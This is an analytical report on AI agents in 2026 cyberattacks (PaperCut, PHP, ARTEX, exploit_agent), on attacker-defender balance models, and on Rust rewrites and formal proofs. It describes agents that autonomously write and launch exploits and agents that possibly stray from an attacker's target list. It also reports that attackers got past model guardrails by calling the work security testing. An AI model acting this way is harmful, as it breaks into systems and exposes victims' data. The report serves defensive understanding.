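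Another security firm, Blackpoint Cyber, found the attacker's working files on a server open to the internet. *Death by a Thousand PaperCuts*, its report, describes notes that read like those of an assistant working for a user, with lists of finished tasks, obstacles and next steps. One file sorts 291 failed targets by cause. In 161 cases the exploit finished without producing the expected result, in 60 it ran commands but could not create an administrator account, and in 56 the server did not accept a change the exploit needed. The remaining 14 were mostly timeouts. The attacker's software could then build a separate list for retrying each type of failure.

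The two accounts seem to agree on the number of compromised systems. Blackpoint Cyber found 517 targets in the first full run on 1 September. If the 291 failures came from that run, about 226 attempts succeeded, which is close to GreyNoise's count of more than 223 compromised systems by the end of that day.

Blackpoint Cyber concludes that AI mattered mainly because it saved labour, since the attack techniques were familiar. Without agents, somebody would have had to diagnose hundreds of failures by hand or give up on those targets. But a person was still in charge. GreyNoise's timeline includes a request for the attacker's permission to continue, and the notes that Blackpoint Cyber recovered mention a long scan the user interrupted. Neither firm shows what the access was for. GreyNoise thinks the attacker may have meant to pass the access on to others or use it for data theft or ransomware.

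The attacker had listed 28 countries for the campaign to avoid, including Russia and China, yet 20 of the 440 victims were in eight of those countries. GreyNoise treats this as an example of agents departing from their instructions, but says it does not know the cause. Blackpoint Cyber found that the attacker changed the list during the campaign, and the database that matched addresses to countries may have contained errors, so the agents may not have disobeyed.

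### The PHP flaws

PaperCut's customers had about four days to install the fix before this attacker started work. Over several months, researchers used AI to develop an exploit for two flaws in PHP, a programming language for websites, before its users had a fix to install. About 70% of websites whose server-side language can be identified use PHP, according to the newsletter of the Center for AI Safety, a research non-profit. The Costa Rica News reports that the faulty code had gone unnoticed for more than ten years, and that one researcher using AI completed in a week an analysis that would normally have taken a specialist team months.

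A cloud provider detected an attempt to exploit the flaws on 17 October 2026, four days before the official fix. On 20 October PHP's maintainers announced that an emergency update was coming. Someone had published a video of an attack and an early copy of the corrected code before the release, so attackers could start comparing it with the old code while website owners still had no official fix to install. After the fix came out on 21 October, the US National Security Agency urged owners to apply it immediately or take their sites offline until they could. Many owners, including some governments, took their sites offline.

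Cloudflare, a company that carries and filters traffic for many websites, detected millions of attempts to exploit the flaws after the announcement. It is unclear from this count how many attempts succeeded or how many came from AI agents. Some may have used exploits that didn't work. Help Net Security's *Google finds AI agent writing and launching exploits* (2026) reports that hundreds of these appeared online after the fix, and defenders had to check each one. AI's role in finding the PHP flaws is therefore much clearer than its role in the attacks.

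The case also exposes a weakness in coordinated disclosure, which relies on few people knowing about a flaw until a fix is ready. If several researchers with AI tools can find the same flaw within months of each other, criminals with similar tools may find it too, so a vendor that is slow to fix it runs a greater risk.

### ARTEX, a ready-made attack tool

The PaperCut attacker built most of the software during the campaign, but other attackers can download ready-made tools. ARTEX is a free program that its developer posted on the code-sharing site GitHub in July 2026. The developer said it was for authorised security testing. It contains no AI model, so users connect it to models from American or Chinese companies. Infosecurity Magazine's *Fully Autonomous Agentic Attacks Are Three Months Away, Google Warns* explains that ARTEX and similar programs manage a group of agents that plan an intrusion,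 scan the target, break in, gain further privileges and move through the network, changing tactics as results come in.

In an alert issued on 13 November, the FBI said attackers had used the program ARTEX since at least August against organisations in finance, government, defence, healthcare, energy and other sectors. Hindustan Times gives further details from the alert. In some intrusions, the attackers went from choosing a target to gaining privileged access in under three hours. In South Korea, they took the personal information of about 67,000 people from financial institutions. Elsewhere, they used a cloud backup service to reach more than 2,250 of its customers' accounts. The FBI believes people with "minimal technical expertise" can use the program.

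ARTEX has worked for some attackers, but a success rate can't be calculated from these cases because nobody knows how many attempts failed. Researchers counted more than 1,600 ARTEX control panels open to the internet in early November, but some may have belonged to legitimate testers, and one attacker may have run several. It is also unclear how often a person had to step in.

Restricting such a tool after its release is difficult. The developer removed ARTEX from GitHub on 8 October, but copies, modified versions and a paid edition still circulate. Safeguards in the models have not stopped its use either. The FBI found that attackers most often connected ARTEX to cheap Chinese models, partly because these showed no visible guardrails once a user described the work as security testing. Some attackers run models on a victim's cloud account. Mandiant dealt with several such break-ins in 2026,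 some of which cost the victim more than $100,000 in one day.

### exploit_agent

In September 2026, Google had not seen an attack that was autonomous from start to finish, according to eSecurity Planet's *Google Warns Hackers Are Turning AI Agents Into Attack Tools*. Two months later, Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) said that attackers' use of agents had crossed "a significant threshold". Its main evidence was a system called exploit_agent, which Google's researchers found on a server that its operator had left exposed.

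The system used several language models, some running on the operator's own machines. It compared the code of popular web applications before and after patch announcements, looked for the flaw, drafted an exploit and launched it without human approval. The same server held data stolen from victims and scripts for later stages of an intrusion, including one that removed back doors left by rival hackers. The configuration file contained comments in Russian. The operator seemed most interested in French media, entertainment and education websites.

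NDTV's *Google Warns 'Era Of Autonomous AI Attacks Has Arrived'* notes that Google did not say how many organisations the operator had attacked or explicitly link the stolen data to an exploit the system had written. The operator could have stolen the data by other means. Google analyst Kelli Vanderlee made a stronger claim in Information Age's *Google uncovers AI hacks with no human input*, calling this the first case Google had identified in which an attacker automated discovery, exploit writing and exploitation to gain unauthorised access to organisations. A comment in the configuration file calls the system a "pilot", which suggests the operator was still trying it out.

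The headline of TechRadar's *Google claims it has seen the first fully autonomous cyberattack* goes beyond this evidence. Google found that the steps from a published patch to an attempted break-in were automated, but somebody still had to set up the system, connect the models and presumably decide which websites to target. Google expected sophisticated, fully autonomous attacks only in the following three to six months, between February and May 2027. It also has a commercial reason to raise the alarm, since Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) promotes the company's defensive products alongside the finding.

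### The numbers behind the race

Attackers have more new flaws to choose from than before. Google's *Vulnerability Discovery and Exploitation Trends in the AI Era* (2026) concludes that AI is measurably changing the pace of discovery and exploitation. Help Net Security reports that Google's analysis found that disclosures and exploits nearly doubled between January and August 2026.

Zero-days have increased less. *Look What You Made Us Patch* (Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues, 2026) counted 90 that attackers exploited in 2025, or about 8 a month, compared with 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. Google's later figures give an average of 11 a month in 2026, with 22 in August alone. If that average covers January to August, the other seven months averaged a little over 9, only slightly more than in 2025. A single bad month does not establish a lasting rise, and the earlier comparison of Glasswing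 firms with Chinese ones found no measurable change in zero-days.

Attackers exploit few of the vulnerabilities that researchers disclose. CNA, a Singaporean news outlet, quotes Josh Bressers of the security firm VulnCheck, who counted 100,000 vulnerabilities disclosed in 2026 by mid-November, of which 1,363 were known to have been exploited. That is about 1.4%, probably an underestimate because some attacks go unnoticed. The share could rise if AI makes exploits so easy to develop that attackers no longer have to be selective.

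Defenders, meanwhile, have been getting slower. The Costa Rica News, citing Verizon's 2026 *Data Breach Investigations Report*, an annual study of security breaches, says organisations took a median of 43 days to finish installing patches, up from 32. It also cites Mandiant's estimate that the average time before attackers exploit a flaw fell from 63 days in 2018 to under seven in 2025. An average like this can hide cases such as PHP, where an attack came before the fix.

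A simple model shows what these times mean together. Suppose that half of all vulnerable machines have the fix after 43 days, half of the remainder after another 43, and so on. The share still open after t days is then:

share open = 0.5^(t/43)

The table compares this with an invented case in which half of the machines have the fix after only 12 hours.

| Time from fix to attack | Still open if half are patched in 43 days | Still open if half are patched in 12 hours |
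|---|---|---|
| 63 days | 36% | practically none |
| 7 days | 89% | less than 0.01% |
| 4 days | 94% | 0.4% |
| 4 hours | 99.7% | 79% |

At the slower rate of patching, cutting the time an attacker needs from 63 days to 7 raises the share of machines still open from 36% to 89%. Cutting it further, to 4 hours, adds only about 11 percentage points, because few machines have the fix after a week. Attackers have therefore already gained most of what speed alone can give them against slow organisations. From now on, AI may help attackers more by letting each one exploit more flaws and pursue more victims at once.

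Modest improvements in patching don't help much against attacks this fast. If half of the machines were patched in about three weeks instead of 43 days, 88% would still be vulnerable on the fourth day, roughly when the PaperCut attacker struck. If half were patched within 12 hours, nearly all would be protected by then, but about 80% would still be vulnerable to an attacker who needed only 4 hours from the release of the fix. This section has no example of an attack that soon after a fix, since the PaperCut attacker's four hours of work began four days after the notice. Attackers with a system like exploit_agent, which watches for new patches, might be able to strike that soon.

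The 43-day figure measures how long organisations took to finish patching. They had usually patched many of their machines earlier, so the model probably overstates how many remain vulnerable. The model also assumes a steady rate of patching, but administrators tend to fix flaws that make the news faster and may never fix forgotten machines. Some devices, such as older refrigeration controllers in French supermarkets, cannot get a patch because their makers no longer support them.

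### The cost of patching in a hurry

When attackers are already exploiting a flaw in an internet-facing system, India's cyber-security agency asks organisations to fix it within 12 hours where feasible. Such targets are hard to meet because there are so many fixes to install. In October 2026 Microsoft released its largest update ever, which addressed more than 1,400 flaws, many of them apparently found with Anthropic's Claude. In November it addressed more than 1,200, nearly 20 times as many as in November 2025, according to the security firm Qualys.

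Every patch can also break something. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security firm CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers, by Microsoft's estimate, grounding flights and disrupting hospitals. In November 2026 a series of outages interrupted people's work, travel and access to their bank accounts. CNA reported on 18 November that the causes were still unclear, but that security experts and American officials thought hurried patching was probably a major factor. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio said companies' patching was at times causing "short-term disruption". Yuval Itzchakov, co-founder of a company that sells automated security testing, said emergency patches now go into core systems within hours, often without full testing, and change components that everything else depends on.

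Nobody had confirmed this explanation, and people who sell security products may be quick to blame AI for an outage. But patching should still be judged by the failures it can cause as well as the flaws it closes. If thousands of organisations install the same untested change on the same day, they can all fail together, much as they might in an attack. Such failures are usually easier to reverse, since nobody is trying to stop the repair. For most flaws the risk of waiting is small, because attackers exploit so few of them, but administrators cannot always tell in advance which ones attackers will exploit.

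### What limited the damage

Some defences worked against agents even where the software was vulnerable. The PaperCut attacker failed to get into a server behind Cloudflare's web application firewall, which filters out suspicious requests before they reach a site. Blackpoint Cyber contained an attack on another PaperCut server before it began tracing the attacker. By November, the US cybersecurity agency CISA had responded to numerous incidents involving ARTEX and similar tools, according to Help Net Security's *ARTEX, Cairn and friends* (2026). CISA recommends dividing networks into separate parts, limiting each account's powers, having fewer internet-facing systems, patching promptly and using logins that resist phishing. It advises organisations to combine these measures because none is sufficient alone.

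AI agents also give defenders more signs of an attack. Google found that current attack tools sacrifice stealth for speed and leave recognisable traces in network traffic and code. Ireland's National Cyber Security Centre suggests using decoys, since hasty agents are likely to touch systems that no legitimate user would. But defenders may not act on an alert in time. The fastest PaperCut takeover took five minutes, and Florian Roth of the security firm Nextron Systems observes that although an alert can arrive in seconds, the decision to take a working system offline may still take an hour.

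Eurasia Review's *AI Is Shrinking The World’s Cyber Defense Window* therefore recommends that organisations decide beforehand who may cut off access in an emergency and which services must keep running. They can then isolate a vulnerable system at once and test the patch before installing it. They should also permanently restrict remote access to what each job requires. A contractor who monitors a machine remotely, for example, may not need permission to change its settings.

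Roth goes further and says organisations should remove any feature, connection or long-lived password they cannot justify keeping. This is inconvenient, but it does not depend on noticing the attacker. Google expects attack tools to become harder to detect, which would make alarms and decoys less useful, but an agent still cannot exploit a flaw in a service it cannot reach.

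## Whether attackers or defenders gain more from the same AI tools

A model that finds flaws for a software maker can also find them for an attacker, so better models do not obviously favour either side. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) conclude in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?* that when both sides increase their efforts, this tends to help attackers at first and defenders later.

They compare fixing software flaws to building a wall along a border. Half a wall is nearly useless because an invader can walk around it, so a complete wall is worth far more than twice as much. Similarly, if a software maker fixes only half of the flaws in its product, attackers can use the other half.

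### The depletion model

Suppose a program has N flaws, of which attackers find A and defenders find D. If the two searches are independent, the number of flaws that only the attackers know about is, on average:

attackers' zero-days = A × (N − D) / N

For example, if a program has 1,000 flaws and each side finds the same share p of them, the formula becomes 1,000 × p × (1 − p).

| Share each side finds | Flaws attackers find | Of these, defenders also find | Only attackers know |
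|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100 | 10 | 90 |
| 50% | 500 | 250 | 250 |
| 90% | 900 | 810 | 90 |
| 99% | 990 | about 980 | about 10 |

When attackers and defenders each find few of the flaws, they rarely find the same ones, so attackers can use nearly everything they find. If there are 1,000 flaws and both sides double their share from 10% to 20%, the number known only to attackers rises from 90 to 160. That number peaks when each side finds half of the flaws, then falls because defenders have already found most of what attackers discover.

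Even if defenders have found 990 of the 1,000 flaws, an attacker who finds 100 at random can expect one of them to be a flaw the defenders missed. That takes about a tenth of the defenders' effort if every flaw is equally hard to find. The last flaws are probably harder for both sides to find than the first, but the example shows that an attack can take much less effort than the defence even when few flaws remain.

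### New code, missing patches and overlapping discoveries

In the model, nobody adds flaws during the search. If programmers instead add 100 flaws a year and defenders fix half of all existing flaws each year, the total settles at 200. If better tools let defenders fix 90% a year, it settles at about 111. But if programmers also use AI to write much more code and add 300 flaws a year, it settles at about 333, more than before the tools improved.

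In *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*, Georgetown University researcher Lohn (2025) thinks AI may currently be adding more vulnerabilities than it removes. Lohn also observes that people have been finding flaws at a rate consistent with an infinite supply. If so, defenders are still far from the point where the number of flaws works in their favour. Mosk's count of disclosures by the Glasswing firms cannot settle this because it does not show how many flaws remain. A paper from Harvard's Belfer Center describes the same race to find flaws and notes that developers can check for common errors before they release a product. Building software without such flaws would be better still.

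In the model, a flaw also becomes harmless once defenders find it, but in practice many machines go without the fix for weeks. If a machine has only a share q of the available fixes, the number of flaws an attacker can use on it becomes 1,000 × p × (1 − q × p).

| Share each side finds | All fixes installed | 80% installed | Half installed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 90 | 92 | 95 |
| 50% | 250 | 300 | 375 |
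| 90% | 90 | 252 | 495 |
| 99% | about 10 | about 206 | about 500 |

If only half of the fixes are installed, improvements in the tools never start to favour defenders. Each improvement leaves attackers with more flaws they can exploit, until both sides have found every flaw and 500 are still open. Even this result overstates the defenders' position, because a published fix also reveals flaws that attackers had missed.

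Attackers and defenders who use similar AI models may find the same flaws, which defenders can then fix. If each side independently finds half of the 1,000 flaws, attackers will have about 250 that defenders don't know about. If similar tools raised the overlap from 50% to 80%, attackers would have only 100. Garfinkel and Dafoe think automated tools' discoveries may well overlap more than human researchers' do, which could offset some of the attackers' early gain. Human researchers' discoveries seem to overlap little. Garfinkel and Dafoe cite Eric Rescorla's argument that attackers are unlikely to rediscover what a defender has found, and a RAND study that supports it without settling the question.

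Lohn shows that a stronger defensive system's advantage depends heavily on how much its findings overlap with the attacker's. Suppose a strong defensive system finds and blocks a million possible ways in, while a weaker attacking system finds only a thousand. If both draw at random from a larger pool, the attacker needs just one that the defender missed. If the stronger system finds everything the weaker one does, every way in that the attacker finds is already blocked. Giving defenders the best model first makes most sense if the second case is closer to the truth.

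Overlap among defenders is a danger, however, because if most companies search their code with the same model, any kind of flaw it misses will remain in all of their code. Lohn suggests instructing AI developers and defenders to vary their methods, which is easier to do with software than with people.

### Attacks that deceive people

An attacker who tricks an employee into handing over a password does not need a software flaw. Garfinkel and Dafoe left such attacks for future work, but their analysis of missile defence offers a useful comparison. Each interceptor has some chance of missing, and a ship cannot surround itself with a solid wall of interceptors. If both sides increase the number of missiles they fire by the same proportion, more of the attacker's missiles get through, and further increases may never start to favour the defender.

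Deceptive messages seem to work much the same way. If one message in 1,000 succeeds, an attacker who sends 1,000 has about a 63% chance of at least one success. If better filters and training cut the success rate to one in 10,000, that chance falls to about 10%, but an attacker who uses AI to write 10,000 equally convincing messages again has about a 63% chance. Defenders can avoid this by changing the system, for example by requiring more than a password to log in.

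*Tipping the Scales* (Withers, 2025), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, reports that experts generally thought deception had benefited more from advanced AI than any other part of cyberattack. That ranking may have changed since the paper was written in September 2025, because the later PaperCut and ARTEX attacks relied on agents that broke into software.

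### Why attackers may gain first

The National Academies' *Implications of AI for Cybersecurity* (2026), a rapid consultation of experts for American decision-makers, predicts that AI will favour attackers in the near term. AI can reduce the steps and time needed for much of an attacker's work, such as finding a flaw or writing a deceptive email. A defender has to check alerts, coordinate several teams and install patches without breaking the systems that depend on them. AI speeds up this work less, because much of the delay comes from people having to agree. Lohn, citing the security writer Bruce Schneier, notes that criminals probably face less bureaucracy than their targets.

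The National Academies think defenders could gain a structural advantage in the longer term. Defenders can see their own systems in full, and AI could let them search for flaws, install patches and watch for intruders continuously instead of occasionally. The National Academies' consultation makes no formal findings or recommendations, and it acknowledges that there is no widely accepted way to measure how well AI attacks or defends. Its forecast is therefore expert judgement, though it is consistent with the pattern in Garfinkel and Dafoe's model.

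Withers starts from a more favourable view of defence and argues that AI had on balance helped defenders until 2025, because it could watch large networks around the clock and respond as fast as an automated attack. Withers still gives most of the discussion to ways this could change, because the consequences for national security would be so serious, not because the evidence for a change is stronger.

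The cost of running AI models may favor attackers. Older security software cost almost nothing to run on one more machine, but the best AI models perform better the longer they run, and every hour costs money. Defenders may not be able to afford a thorough search of all their systems, while an attacker can concentrate on a small part of them.

The attacker's advantage depends heavily on who pays to search for flaws. Suppose a thorough search of one program costs $10,000 and a company uses 500 programs. Searching them all would cost the company $5 million, while an attacker could search five of them for $50,000. But if the makers of those programs pay for the searches, and each program has 1,000 corporate customers, each customer's share is only $5,000. The argument that attackers gain more is therefore strongest for software that one organisation wrote for itself, and much weaker for a browser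 or an operating system. According to Withers, the price of a given level of AI ability has also fallen at least tenfold a year since 2020, although the newest models have stayed expensive.

Withers also worries about fully automated attacks. Sophisticated operations used to take months of planning and thousands of hours of labour, which may be one reason cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's invasion of Ukraine in 2022. If AI cut the preparation to days, a government could add such attacks to a military plan at short notice. Two governments that automated both attack and retaliation might also escalate faster than their diplomats could negotiate. This danger would remain even if defenders stopped a larger share of attacks, because it comes from the speed of those that succeed.

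Attackers can usually tolerate AI's mistakes better than defenders can. The PaperCut attacker's agents failed against hundreds of targets with little consequence for the attacker, whereas a defensive agent that wrongly shuts down a hospital's servers disrupts the hospital just as an attack could. But Lohn points out that failed attacks can reveal the attacker's methods and infrastructure. Defenders share this information with one another and sometimes use it to trace attacks to their source.

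### Why defenders may still come out ahead

Lohn collected nine arguments for each side from earlier research and concluded that no single answer covers them all. Two of the best known can both be true. The one favouring attackers is that they need only one success, and the one favouring defenders is that an attacker must get through every layer of defence. Suppose a target has four layers and an attacker has a 20% chance of getting through each. A single attempt succeeds only 0.16% of the time, but 1,000 independent attempts have about an 80% chance of at least one success. Adding a fifth layer of the same strength cuts that to about 27%. AI lets attackers make more attempts, and defenders can respond by adding layers, as long as the layers do not share a weakness and somebody maintains them.

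Defenders also control how their own systems are set up. They can remove a connection, keep a backup offline or leave a dangerous machine under manual control, which limits the damage no matter how skilled the attacker is. Lohn warns that AI could weaken this advantage too. If a company replaces its human operators with AI agents and removes the manual controls, it gives attackers another target and leaves itself without a fallback.

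Defenders also have an advantage in computing power. A company can run a large model on its own network and scan a gigabyte of software for flaws. An intruder inside that network would have to use a small model, or send data out to a larger one and risk discovery. Attackers who search public code on their own machines do not have this problem, and AI agents that can work without outside instructions would reduce it for intruders.

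### Whether success is easier to check in attack

AI developers often train models by letting them attempt a task many times and rewarding success, which works best if a program can score the result. Withers notes that a program can often score the discovery and exploitation of flaws at scale. For example, it can check whether an exploit ran a command on the target. Defenders have no equally simple test, since a network with no signs of intrusion may be secure or may contain an undetected intruder. If developers can train attack skills more easily than defence skills, AI could improve faster at attack.

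Withers does not compare how easily attackers and defenders can check their work. Attackers have an advantage here, but mostly over the later parts of defence. Defenders must find flaws before they can fix them, so automatic scoring of discoveries helps them too. A program can also check whether a patch stops a known exploit and whether the software still passes its tests. It is much harder to check that no other flaw remains, or that the patch will not cause trouble in some customer's unusual setup.

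### Experiments with both roles

The AI Cyber Challenge, a competition run by the US military's research agency DARPA, showed that AI can patch software automatically. This could help defenders more than attackers, because both sides need to find vulnerabilities but only defenders need to fix them. However, the competition did not show how well the patches would hold up under attack.

Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues (2025), in *Cybersecurity AI*, tested AI attackers and defenders against each other in 23 matches on Hack The Box, a training platform for hackers. In each match, two teams received identical vulnerable machines and had 15 minutes to protect their own and break into the other team's. Each team had one attacking and one defending agent, both running on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4. The defender had full administrator access to its machine, while the attacker started with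 only its target's network address.

Each match had two teams, so there were 46 attempts at each role. The last row of the table follows from the first, because every machine the attacker did not enter stayed free of intruders.

| Measure of success | Successes out of 46 | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Attacker gained access to the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defender fixed at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
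| Defender fixed a flaw and all services kept running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defender fixed a flaw, services kept running and nobody broke in | 7 | 15.2% |
| Nobody broke in, whatever the defender did | 33 | 71.7% |

Defence looks far easier than attack if defenders only have to fix one flaw, and this difference was statistically significant. The advantage disappears if they must also keep the machine's services running. Defending agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login, and lost points when a service stopped. At the strictest standard, defenders succeeded about half as often as attackers, but with so few matches, a difference of that size could easily arise by chance.

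Balassone and colleagues interpret the results as evidence against the claim that AI inherently favours attackers, but the evidence is weak. Even with the middle definition, under which the two rates were closest, the data are compatible with an attacker lead of 22 percentage points or a defender lead of 14. The strictest definition is harsh on defenders because it counts a defence as failed if the defender fixed nothing, even when nobody broke in. The loosest would count a defence as successful even if it held only because the attacker was incompetent.

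The contest also compared success rates on two different tasks rather than what each side must spend. People sometimes had to redirect the agents, and the 15-minute limit left little time for an attack with several stages. Two of the researchers work for Alias Robotics, whose software ran the agents, and the paper urges defenders to adopt tools of that kind. Balassone and colleagues also suggest that language models are naturally better at recognising problems than at inventing attacks, but the exploits that Mythos Preview wrote a year later give good reason to doubt this. The contest's most useful result is probably the fall from 54% to 24%, because real defenders cannot count a patch that takes the service down as a success.

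### Organisations with old systems and few staff

Murphy and Stone (2025) point out in *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders* that the later advantage for defenders depends on companies investing in defence. If attackers invest and a company does not, the attackers gain, however good the available defensive tools are. Murphy and Stone are concerned with "trailing-edge" organisations, those furthest behind in security. A typical example is a small water company that runs old software and has no security staff.

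A shortage of skilled attackers may have protected such organisations until now. Murphy and Stone cite research on Conti, a criminal group that locked victims' data and demanded ransom. Conti advertised jobs that required extensive knowledge and training, which suggests that it could have attacked more victims if it had found more qualified people. AI agents can do some of this work, so criminals may find it worthwhile to spend a few dollars of computing on targets that did not justify an expert's time.

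The same agents could help defenders. Lohn thinks that widely available AI with expert skills could let any organisation protect itself as well as the best-defended companies do today. Small organisations might become harder targets than large ones, since they have fewer systems to attack. But someone has to buy the tool, give it access to the network and deal with what it finds. Withers expects overburdened defenders to adopt advanced AI only if it offers clear benefits and is ready to use.

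Defenders can gain on average while the weakest of them lose. Suppose that 90 well-run organisations each have a 10% chance of a serious breach in a year and 10 weak ones each have a 30% chance, which makes 12 expected breaches. If AI then cuts the risk to 4% for the well-run organisations but doubles it to 60% for the weak ones, the expected number of breaches falls by a fifth, to 9.6.

If every breach did the same harm, this would reduce total harm. But suppose the 10 weak organisations supply water and power, and a breach of one of them does ten times as much harm as a breach of any other organisation. Total expected harm then rises by more than 60%, from 39 units to 63.6, even though the number of breaches falls. Criminals who can no longer get into the well-run companies may also turn to the rest, raising their risk further.

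### Which balance matters for catastrophe

Lawfare's *Understanding the Offense's Systemwide Advantage in Cyberspace* distinguishes five levels for measuring the balance, from a single system facing a particular threat to cyberspace as a whole. The average across cyberspace is a poor guide to existential risk, because nearly all breaches have no chance of causing a catastrophe. The risk of a stolen AI model or a false nuclear warning depends on whether a capable attacker can break into one particular system. The owner of that system may be able to buy far better protection than most companies, but it also faces attackers who pursue only valuable targets.

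For infrastructure, how many systems fail at once matters more than how many fail on average. Suppose 100 power companies each have a 5% chance of a breach in a year. If the breaches are independent, about five companies will be breached in a typical year, and the others can help them recover. If all 100 rely on one AI defender that has a 5% chance of failing everywhere at once, the expected number of breaches is still five, but all 100 companies could go down together. A shared defensive tool can therefore make the worst case more likely even if it reduces everyday breaches.

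How long attackers hold the advantage also matters, because defenders who catch up later cannot reverse an existential catastrophe. Suppose attackers have a 5% chance each year of causing a disastrous breach while they hold the advantage. The total chance is about 10% over two years and about 40% over ten. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) cautions that developing AI for defence may also speed up attack, sometimes in unpredictable ways. A new defensive tool could therefore shorten the dangerous period if defenders adopt it quickly, or raise the yearly risk if attackers use it first.

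## Rewriting and proving software so that flaws do not arise

In late October 2026, days after the emergency over the PHP flaws, OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman told an Oracle conference that it was "too hard to patch every bug one by one" in all the software that companies depend on, according to Business Standard's *Altman urges firms to prioritise AI security over productivity gains*. In an interview quoted by the Center for AI Safety, he said defenders would have to "completely switch the defense model". Altman has a commercial interest in this argument, since OpenAI is Oracle's partner in a new service for finding and fixing flaws, as TechRadar's *'AI is not creating the problem'* reports. But the same article reports that a recent quarterly update from Oracle addressed about 3,000 issues, which gives some idea of the workload.

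A patch protects a machine only if somebody finds the flaw, fixes it and installs the fix before an attacker strikes, and programmers keep adding new flaws. Automatic patching, which DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge demonstrated, speeds up one of these steps. Altman still wants companies to fix the flaws they find, and he would add services that watch traffic and block attacks, but those services leave the flaws in place. Developers can instead prevent flaws by using a programming language that rules out a whole class of them, or by proving mathematically that a program does what it should.

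### What memory-safe languages rule out

Programmers who use C or C++ have to manage memory themselves. If they forget to check the length of some data, the program may write past the end of its allotted space and overwrite other data, and an attacker can sometimes use this error to take control. If they release a piece of memory and then use it again, an attacker may have put something else there in the meantime.

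Rust, the most widely used language designed to prevent such errors without slowing programs down, gives every value a single owner. When the owner is no longer in use, the program releases the memory, and the compiler (which turns source code into a runnable program) rejects any code that would use the value afterwards. The compiler can't always determine in advance whether a program will try to access a position beyond the end of a list, so it inserts a check that stops the program if that happens. The crash still makes the program unavailable, but it doesn't give the attacker control.

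*The Great Refactor* (2025), a proposal from the Washington think tank Institute for Progress, attributes around 70% of vulnerabilities in C and C++ code to memory errors. It also reports that the share of Android's vulnerabilities caused by memory errors fell from 76% to 24% over six years. If the number of other vulnerabilities stayed the same, the number caused by memory errors fell by about 90%. Mozilla reviewed security bugs in one component of Firefox and found a large overlap between memory errors and the most severe problems.

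The other 30% or so of flaws would remain, including missing permission checks and badly designed logins. For example, the Log4j flaw of 2021 was in a library written in Java, a language that already prevents most memory errors. Chinese hackers and ransomware gangs used the flaw to get into critical systems worldwide.

Rust also lets programmers switch off some of the compiler's checks inside blocks marked "unsafe", which they need for jobs such as calling a library written in C. Lyu (2020) studied 186 reports of memory-safety bugs in Rust software and found that all of them required unsafe code. Reviewers can therefore concentrate on the code marked unsafe, provided programmers have marked the dangerous parts correctly.

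### The port of Bun

Rewriting a large program used to take so long that most owners didn't consider it. The best-documented attempt to do it with AI is the rewrite of Bun, a program that runs JavaScript code outside a web browser and gets over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, works for Anthropic, which bought Bun in December 2025. Sumner's *Rewriting Bun in Rust* described in July 2026 how he had moved it to Rust from Zig, a language that leaves memory management to the programmer, much as C does.

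The Zig version had 535,496 lines. Sumner used an early version of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, running up to about 64 copies at once, and finished the rewrite in 11 days in May. The computing would have cost about $165,000 at Anthropic's list prices. He estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed a year.

Sumner first spent three hours working out with the model how each Zig pattern should look in Rust. Agents then traced how long each piece of data had to stay in memory. After a trial on three files, they translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each translation, two others reviewed it assuming it was wrong, and a fourth made corrections. Two minutes into the full run, agents began undoing one another's work, so Sumner had them stop using the commands responsible. For most of the 11 days, he monitored the output, and when he saw a recurring mistake, he changed the agents'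 instructions instead of fixing the code by hand.

The final test was Bun's existing test suite, which makes more than a million checks. The suite is written in TypeScript, so the same tests worked on both versions. Sumner merged the new code once every test passed. Anthropic's Claude Code has used the new version since June. Willison (2026), a software developer, looked inside his own copy of Claude Code and found the names of 563 Rust files. The new version reached Bun's stable release by late August.

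Moving Bun from Zig to Rust made one bug less dangerous. The port accidentally lowered a limit on the number of file names Bun could handle, which exposed a counting error carried over from the Zig code. The error made the Rust version crash. Bun's Zig builds for macOS and Linux had no length checks, so the same error there could have written past the end of a list.

However, nobody has shown that the Rust version has fewer flaws an attacker could exploit. Sumner lists 128 bugs it fixes, but they range from crashes to miscoloured help text. The port also introduced 19 known errors, since fixed, mostly where code that looks the same in both languages behaves differently. Anthropic's own AI tool did the 11 rounds of security review he describes. About 27,000 of the 780,000 lines of Rust are in unsafe blocks, and Bun still relies on large C and C++ libraries for running JavaScript and encryption.

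Unsafe code was not always marked as unsafe either. *Bun Rust Rewrite* (abhay-byte, 2026) summarises a May bug report about a function in the supposedly safe code that could leave a reference to memory the program had already released. The proposed fix was to mark the function as unsafe, which warns programmers about the danger but leaves them to avoid it.

Kelley (2026), who created Zig, asks in *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* why tests that missed so many bugs in the old code should be trusted to check a million new lines. The objection is fair for logic errors but weaker for memory errors, because the Rust compiler checks for many of those independently of the tests. Kelley also thinks Bun's developers could have removed the bugs from the Zig version by spending more time on them, though he admits he hadn't expected AI to manage the port at all.

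Earlier tools did far worse. *C-to-Rust Fallacy* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2026) tested four translation tools on 116 C programs with known memory flaws. Of the 464 translations, 342 did not compile. An AI agent repaired all but 51 of these, but 177 translations kept the original flaw, and the tools introduced 77 new bugs. All four tools date from before May 2025 and only two used language models, so the study is a poor guide to current agents, but it does show that translating a program into Rust doesn't by itself make it safe.

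### From specification to checked proof

A formal proof can rule out errors that Rust cannot, because the developers choose what to prove. They write a specification, an exact statement of what the program must do, and then prove that the program meets it for every possible input. A separate program, the checker, checks the proof.

Suppose a program stores n numbers in positions 0 to n − 1, and a user asks for the number in position i. The specification has two requirements:

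1. The program never reads a position outside the list.
2. If position i exists, the program returns the number stored there.

The program is one line:

`if 0 ≤ i and i < n, return list[i]; otherwise return "error"`

The proof has two cases. If the condition is true, position i exists and the program returns the number stored there, which satisfies both requirements. If the condition is false, the program reads nothing, which satisfies the first requirement. The second requirement does not apply in this case because position i does not exist. Every i falls under one of these cases, so no input can make the program break the specification.

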